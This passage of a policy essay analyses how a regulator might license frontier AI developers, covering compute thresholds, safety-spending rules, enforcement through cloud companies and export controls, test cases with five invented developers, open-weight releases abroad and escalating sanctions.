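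An expiry date on a restriction, such as the July FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit on suspending a model, reduces the damage if the restriction is mistaken or malicious. An expiry date on the whole rule is riskier. Congress could correct a badly chosen minimum when the rule came up for renewal, but companies opposed to the rule would only have to block the vote to end it. It would be safer to keep the duty in force and require the regulator to review the numbers every two years.

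Outside judges of compliance could restrain both companies and officials if neither controlled them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks and other issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that neutral sources fund the writing of standards and that industry money go only towards shared testing equipment. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning highly rated ones to developers at random, which would stop a company from choosing a lenient evaluator. Google would let companies respond to an auditor's findings before the report was final, and would keep the report confidential. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets, but outsiders could not tell whether an auditor had softened its conclusions.

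Moving the judges into government would solve the problem of who pays them but expose them to political pressure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation lost its director, Chris Fall, in July after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. An evaluator who can lose a job for having worked at a company is badly placed to clear that company of a lapse. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and auditing to a regulator under White House control. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article on lessons from past financial crises, warns against letting an industry body replace public oversight. Capture by government and capture by industry are both real dangers, which is a reason to let independent evaluators establish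 the facts and to require an agency to prove a lapse in court before it can withdraw access.

Seats for people who don't hold licences are probably the weakest of these protections. FINRA has faced complaints of leniency even though its public governors must outnumber its industry representatives. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. Google's plan calls for a mix of independent and industry directors but doesn't specify which would have the majority. Start-ups on the board would resist a rule that shut them out, as Maine's waiting sternmen might have if they'd had a vote, but they would have little reason to resist a rule that was too weak. Representatives of hospitals, power companies and others whom an AI-assisted attack could harm would have reason to resist a weak rule, but they would need their own technical staff to argue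 with the developers' experts.

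## A trial rule for compute and release, tested on five developers

Whoever judges compliance needs a definite rule. The rule below is a hypothetical one for analysis. Nobody has proposed it as a whole, although some of its parts already exist in export law or published plans.

A developer would need a licence once it used more than 10^26 operations a year to develop AI. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, that much computing costs about $140 million. The total covers the whole company, including failed runs and generating synthetic training data, so nobody has to decide which operations belong to which model.

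| Clause | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Gate | A current licence for large-scale computing, training, internal use and release |
| Safety spending | 5 per cent of AI development spending, and at least $10 million |
| Objections | If the head of safety signs an objection, the company must resolve it before going ahead |
| Reporting | Regular searches for incidents, honest reports, and repairs by an agreed date |
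| Newcomers | A provisional licence for up to 10^27 operations a year, until the second yearly renewal |
| Transfer | No sale or lease of licences; an incident record follows the controlling owners, the executives responsible and the model |
| Renewal | The licence expires each year unless the developer has met the conditions |
| Sanctions | Time to repair a lapse, then growing cuts in development computing, then a ban on new releases, then loss of the licence |
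| Audits | Resident evaluators at established developers, visits to newcomers, and a test of every model before release |

The 5 per cent figure is a guess, close to the 6 per cent of research computing that Anthropic measured in one week. The $10 million minimum affects only developers spending less than $200 million a year and ensures that they can still afford enough people to test a model.

The rule applies to existing developers from the first day. For newcomers, the limit of 10^27 operations allows about $1.4 billion of computing a year, so a newcomer could grow to ten times the licensing threshold and still be much smaller than the leaders.

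### Enforcement by cloud companies and chip sellers

A cloud company would have to confirm that a customer held a licence before renting a large cluster to them. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would require data centres to hold their own licence if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. Those data centres would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were.

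US export law already requires some checks of this kind. In 2009 and again in 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, advised that renting out computing power was not an export. A data centre in a third country could therefore rent advanced chips to a Chinese company that could not buy them without a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

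BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know the centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which would take roughly ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so it is far smaller than a frontier cluster.

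If a data centre starts serving such companies after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator must then obtain a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale. The threshold also applies to the combined capacity of data centres that work together as one system, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work among them. A licensing law for developers could use the same method, but with the requirement depending on whether the customer has a current licence instead of where it is based.

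An older BIS programme is an even closer model. Under the Data Center Validated End-User rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), BIS could approve a foreign data centre in advance, and exporters could then supply it without a licence for each shipment. In return, the operator had to allow on-site reviews and report twice a year on its chips, its customers and what they used the chips for. Statements in the application counted as "continuing representations", so the operator had to report any important change promptly. BIS could suspend or revoke all or part of the approval.

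BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, added in January 2025, required operators to get a yearly security certificate from an outside assessor and to report to BIS whenever they failed to meet a requirement. The guidelines were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide chip licensing that BIS never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026. They show how to write continuing conditions into law, but provide no evidence about whether the conditions work.

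A cloud company can see only part of what a licence would cover, because its billing records show only how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Performing 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly 8,000 chips running for a year, which no provider would overlook. But a developer could split the work among three providers, so each provider would have to report its large customers to a regulator that added up the totals.

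Billing records do not show whether a customer is training a model, serving users or testing safeguards. A cloud company could learn more by inspecting the customer's data, but few customers would accept that from a possible competitor. Cloud companies can therefore enforce the licence and the limits on computing, while evaluators inside the developer check the safety spending.

Customer checks also fail when a developer owns its data centres, as Google does. The regulator would then need chip makers to report large sales and name each buyer's ultimate owner. Export law cannot require these reports for an American company that trains its models at home, because nothing crosses a border. Congress would have to pass a new law.

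American officials depend more on promises when chips go abroad. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain advanced chips bound for China and began judging applications case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). One condition in the Federal Register text is that the recipient will use rigorous customer checks to keep out unauthorised remote users. American officials would find it hard to verify those checks inside a Chinese data centre.

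### One licence from training to release

In the Lawfare article *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) divides the making of a frontier model into acquiring hardware, training and deployment. A government could grant one licence before development begins and make the developer meet conditions throughout to keep it. It could instead issue separate licences, so that Microsoft, for example, would need one for a data centre, and OpenAI one to train a model there and another to deploy it. Or it could license only deployment, but refuse models trained unsafely.

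Licensing only deployment would involve the least paperwork, but the regulator would act only after training. A developer might spend $1 billion on training before learning that its methods disqualified the model, and would then press hard for an exception.

The trial rule gives the developer one licence, which the cloud company has a separate duty to check. If the developer cuts its safety budget halfway through a training run, it puts both the rest of that run and the eventual release at risk. But one dispute could stop everything the developer does, so the regulator should be able to suspend permission for a single activity.

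Release is the easiest stage to police because it happens in public. The regulator could publish a list of licensed developers and tested models, which cloud platforms and business customers could check before using a new model. Each model would still need to be tested, even if its developer had a licence. Smith wants evaluations at regular intervals during training, before deployment and afterwards, because developers often discover what a model can do only once people are using it.

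Internal use is harder to see. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would count it as deployment, so the same safety standards would apply whether or not a model had outside users. The plan would also let senior officials order an immediate halt to dangerous work, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The trial rule would need a similar emergency power, because its sanctions for neglecting safety work are too slow to address an imminent danger.

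### Results for five invented developers

| Developer | Result under the rule | Result it should get | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich incumbent that ignores its safety team | Passes | Sanctions until it deals with the team's warnings | Objections |
| Careful start-up of 40 people with no record | Passes provisionally | The same | None at first; the newcomers' limit if it grows quickly |
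| Spin-off formed after an incident | Passes provisionally if it hides who runs it | Depends on who runs it | Transfer |
| Company that uses its model only internally | Fails, if the regulator finds it | Fails until it spends more on safety | Gate, if the company owns its chips |
| Foreign developer that publishes its weights | Never applies | A test before publication | Gate |

**The rich incumbent** spends $20 billion a year on development and $1.2 billion on safety, which is more than the required 5 per cent. Its safety researchers write a memo warning that a new model helps hackers too readily. Executives release the model a week later. The head of safety, whom they appointed for being agreeable, signs no objection, and the company formally meets every condition.

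The rule should not depend on the resident evaluators noticing that the team's test results contradict its approval. It would be stronger if any senior safety researcher could file an objection with the evaluators, who would have two weeks to uphold or dismiss it. Without a deadline, one stubborn employee could block a release indefinitely.

**The careful start-up** spends $140 million a year on renting computing and $20 million on everything else. Five per cent of its spending is $8 million, so the $10 million minimum applies. It already spends $12 million on safety, mostly on computing time for tests, so it qualifies without changing anything.

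A careless start-up with the same budget would also qualify if it paid for the same work. Neither has a record that would help the regulator tell them apart, so the regulator would rely on the computing limit and model tests to protect against the careless one. The limit would start to hold back the careful start-up if it made a discovery, raised $3 billion and wanted to expand at once. The regulator could raise the limit early for a newcomer that accepted resident evaluators and did well under their scrutiny for six months.

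In the case of **the spin-off**, thieves copy a large developer's model, and an executive hides this from the regulator. When the regulator finds out, the executive leaves with 60 colleagues and raises $3 billion for a new company. The old licence does not transfer, so the new company applies as a newcomer. If it names the executive as a manager, the regulator can refuse the application. But the executive could avoid being named by owning no shares and working as an "adviser".

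Checks on ownership, such as those BIS now requires of data centres, would miss an adviser with no shares. The application should therefore name everyone who directs the company's research or releases, whatever their title, and a false answer should end the licence. Until the regulator discovers the deception, the newcomers' limit would at least keep the spin-off to less than half of the computing its $3 billion could buy. If the founders were instead the employees who had reported the theft, they should receive a provisional licence like any other newcomer.

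**The company that never releases its model** is an investment firm. It spends $2 billion a year on AI that trades shares and improves the firm's own software, and 1 per cent of that goes on safety. A rule that applied only to release would not affect it, but the trial rule would refuse it a licence until it raised its safety spending from $20 million to $100 million.

The regulator has to find the firm first. Reports from cloud companies would reveal it if it rented its computing power, but if it bought chips through several subsidiaries, only a sales register that identified their common owner would. The firm also has no customers to report strange behaviour by its models. ARI proposes that developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research, including the share of computing that AI systems use without human direction. These reports would give evaluators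 a place to start. Once the regulator found a serious lapse, it could suspend this firm more easily than the others, because nobody outside depends on its models.

### The developer that publishes its weights abroad

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, is a real example of the fifth kind of developer. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot offered the model as an online service on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains, for an earlier Kimi model, that publishing the weights allows other organisations to run and modify the model themselves. Moonshot needs no American licence to publish the weights, and no government can recall published copies.

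Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models by finding when a closed model first reached the same benchmark score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index and found an average gap of four months since January.

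Both measures compare publicly available models, and the leading companies may be further ahead in private. The scores also combine many abilities, so a model three months behind overall could have a smaller or larger gap in biology or hacking.

If the gap stays at about three months, a national gate can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but cannot prevent it. Suppose an American developer must stop its best model from helping hackers. Attackers may be able to download a similar model three months later and remove its safeguards. Software companies could use those months to find and fix the most serious flaws in their software, but that would be too little time to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

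A national gate does more to address the danger of losing control of a model. That danger is likely to appear first in the most capable systems. The leading American companies often use these systems internally before anyone else has them, and the gate covers those companies regardless of what Moonshot publishes.

The gap also limits how much delay one country can impose on its own developers. A two-week delay would use up 15 per cent of a 93-day lead. If every American developer faced a six-month delay and Moonshot kept its pace, the best public model would come from a developer outside the rule. This is a reason to keep routine checks short and save long delays for models with serious faults.

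Chip controls give the United States some influence over foreign developers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The November export rule could make that shortage worse by restricting the American chips Moonshot can rent abroad. But once Moonshot publishes a model, other companies can serve it on their own hardware, so chip controls restrict training more than use.

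A government could also forbid domestic cloud companies from hosting an untested foreign model. That would keep many businesses from using it, but would not stop a criminal from running it on a few servers. Testers would have little time to examine the model before its weights became public. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, they had 12 days between the launch of the online service and the promised release of the weights.

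US law does little to control the publication of weights. The 2025 data-centre guidelines exempted intentional publication, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed the export category for model weights. The trial rule would require a domestic developer such as Amazon to pass a test before publishing weights. That test should be stricter than the one for an online service, because copies of the model would remain available even if the licence were later withdrawn. The United States would need an agreement with China to apply the same test to Moonshot.

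### Withdrawing access from a company that others need

If hospitals and banks depend on a company's models, the company may doubt that the regulator would revoke its licence, and that doubt weakens the threat.

Suppose a developer would lose $8 billion of future profit without its licence, but thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the regulator would revoke it after catching a violation. Its expected loss is $80 million. If a temporary cut in its computing would cost it $500 million, and it thinks the regulator is 80 per cent likely to impose one, its expected loss is $400 million. The temporary cut would deter the developer more because it thinks the regulator is much more likely to use it.

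BIS has tended to give existing users time or another way to continue. In 2023 it extended permission for two South Korean chip makers, Samsung and SK hynix, to bring controlled equipment into their factories in China. BIS said it had worked with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole, Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix* (2025). In 2025, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People’s Republic of China* withdrew the companies' special status with 120 days' notice. They then received yearly licences, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article by the data-centre company Introl.

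BIS was similarly cautious with data centres in 2026. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS clarified in June that chips for Chinese-owned companies needed a licence anywhere in the world, but it did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using the chips they had. The November rule gave data centres already serving such companies 90 days to obtain a licence. None of these cases involved neglected safety work, but they suggest that a regulator would hesitate to shut down a large AI developer immediately.

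Refusing a developer new chips is easier than taking away its old ones, and the 2025 data-centre guidelines listed refusal as a penalty alongside revocation. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. If every developer's capacity grew at that rate, a developer that could add no chips for six months would end up with half its rivals' capacity, but its existing customers would keep their service.

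A cap on development computing would not affect customers either, but it is harder to enforce because the same chips can train a model or serve users. The resident evaluators would have to check records of how the chips were used.

Partial sanctions have to increase, or a rich developer will treat them as a fee. Under the trial rule, a developer that did not repair a lapse in time could lose 10 per cent of its development computing in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, and so on. Suppose the incumbent stops all the required safety work, saving $1 billion a year, or about $83 million a month. If access is worth $5 billion a year to the incumbent and its loss is proportional to the cut, the penalties are about $42 million, $83 million and $125 million in the first three months. By the end of the third month the total penalties equal the total savings, and the monthly penalty keeps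 rising after that.

This calculation starts when the regulator acts. If the developer had hidden the lapse for six months, it would already have saved $500 million and could keep that money by complying as soon as it was caught. It should therefore have to make up the missing safety spending in full and pay a penalty.

The threat of the last step, revoking the licence, would still be hard to believe unless customers could switch suppliers. The regulator could require each large developer to keep a tested plan for moving hospitals and other essential users to another supplier. It could also let an outside operator run the developer's existing models during the move, provided the models were safe to use.
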